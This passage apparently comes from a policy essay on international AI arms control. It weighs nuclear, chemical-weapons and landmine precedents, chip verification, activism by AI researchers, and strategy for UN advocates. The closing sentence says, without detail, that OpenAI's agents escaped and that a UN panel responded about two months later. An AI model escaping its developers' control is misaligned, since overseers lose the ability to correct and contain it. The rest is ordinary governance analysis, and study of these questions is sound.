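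Inspectors of AI would still be in a better position than inspectors of biological weapons, because chips, unlike dangerous cultures, cannot be grown in a laboratory from a few cells. The advantage will shrink if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

Counting chips also reveals little about how a finished model will behave. Under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI researchers have no comparable measurement that specialists everywhere would accept as proof that a model is safe.

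*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing inspection methods first on American chip exports. That would give inspectors practice, but China may distrust checks designed to deny it chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study that draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan: rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

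Wasil and colleagues conclude from five security agreements that verification is essential, but their examples also suggest that it is not enough. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) confirmed that Iran had broken the rules. Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining the treaty against them, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria. If an AI treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, the United States and China could use their own vetoes to protect themselves.

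### AI researchers as an expert network

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to help lead arms control, arguing that diplomats cannot define or detect the dangers of military AI by themselves. They think it may be too early for binding limits and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about military AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Scharre and Lamberth consider a ban on all military AI infeasible but think narrower limits might work. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, Maas argues from nuclear history that organised expert communities can get arms control started.

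Many of the specialists who opposed missile defence taught at universities, so a treaty did not threaten their employers. Many leading AI researchers, however, work for the companies a treaty would restrict. This gives them a conflict of interest but can also give them power. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) described them as both an epistemic community and scarce workers whom companies would struggle to replace.

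Belfield's best evidence came from 2018. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and Google decided not to renew it. Fifty researchers announced a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST over its work with an arms company, and the university soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. Belfield expected researchers to keep some influence, but was unsure whether they would stay united and in short supply.

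Leading AI companies have since moved closer to the armed forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between these companies and defence contractors to build military tools. Chesterman recounts that Anthropic clashed publicly with the Pentagon in early 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that its model Claude not make lethal decisions or carry out domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's management was disputing the terms of military work, not opposing the work itself as Google's employees had.

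Belfield also thought the campaign against autonomous weapons had prospects similar to those of the landmine campaign at the same stage. This was optimistic even in February 2020, when the autonomous weapons campaign was nearly seven years old, because the landmine campaign already had a treaty in force at that age. The autonomous weapons campaign is now more than thirteen years old and still has no treaty.

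### The case against precedents

Some experts see nuclear comparisons as an "irrelevant distraction", according to FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from a Finnish research institute. They have good reasons. Governments developed nuclear weapons for one main purpose, while private companies are developing AI for thousands. Hiroshima left little doubt about what the bomb could do, whereas people still disagree about what AI could do. It is also impossible to know whether the Baruch Plan would have worked without the Cold War.

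People can also pick the precedent that suits a policy they already favour. Nuclear history has inspired proposals both for an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA and for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and argued that many of these lessons do not depend on AI closely resembling nuclear technology. Nuclear strategy provides precise terms for discussing rivalry. Failures can serve as warnings. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope of keeping a long, secret lead. The 1946 proposals also make it easier to discuss bold ideas such as international ownership of dangerous technology.

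Hatz's argument is strongest for warnings. If governments could not keep the secrets of a guarded wartime laboratory, a company is unlikely to do better with files that a spy can copy in minutes. The argument is weaker for bold ideas, because a plan can be respectable and still fail for the same reasons as before. The review also covered only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, so it was likely to find the comparison useful.

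### What each view would advise

An advocate at the UN who wants governments to forbid any AI that people cannot reliably control would plan the next year quite differently depending on which of the three explanations of how expert networks succeed they accepted.

Haas's theory suggests producing a trusted scientific assessment and then getting people who understand it into the ministries that matter. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) warned that one body was unlikely to be fast, rigorous and widely representative at once. It recommended a UN report that governments would help to write, as they do for climate change, and a separate annual report by independent scientists. A full climate assessment takes five to seven years. Governments instead made the UN's AI panel independent, which allows it to work faster but gives officials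 less reason to feel that the findings are theirs. Advocates would also need to press companies for data, because AI developers hold much of the latest evidence, whereas any scientist with the right instrument could measure CFCs in the air.

Sceptics would send the advocate to Washington, Beijing and the companies to find AI's equivalent of DuPont, a large company that expects rules at home and wants its competitors to face them too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty among the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. In that treaty, the superpowers agreed to stop other countries from getting a weapon that they kept themselves. The United States and China might like a similar bargain for AI, but countries that already feel excluded would object. Wasil and colleagues suggest offering those countries a share of AI's benefits,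 much as the IAEA supports peaceful nuclear energy.

Those who stress framing would choose one act to ban that anybody can understand, and find people outside the AI industry to speak against it. They would take the proposal to a forum that decides by vote if the great powers blocked it. Cihon and colleagues warn that agreements tend to have either many members or strict rules. They mention a proposal to divide military AI among several small treaties, so that powerful states could join at least a few.

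The most serious conflict concerns the choice of forum. A vote in the General Assembly could produce a clear ban without the two countries that lead in AI, while talks designed to keep both countries involved would probably produce something much weaker.

The advice on evidence also conflicts. An assessment gains trust by reporting that experts disagree about loss of control, but that disagreement is hard to campaign on. Both of the UN panel's first co-chairs had already backed the 2025 call for red lines. Their fame brings the panel attention, but a hostile government can use their support for the call to question the panel's neutrality.

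Companies pose a further difficulty. Assessors need their data and sceptics want their political support, but campaigners usually need somebody to blame. A company under public attack may stop cooperating with assessors and sceptics.

Campaigners do best soon after an alarming event, while ministers are paying attention, but experts need time to find out what happened. Advocates who speak at once may get the facts wrong, as Sagan did about the oil fires in Kuwait. The UN panel published its brief about two months after OpenAI's agents escaped, and ministers may turn to other issues during a delay that long.
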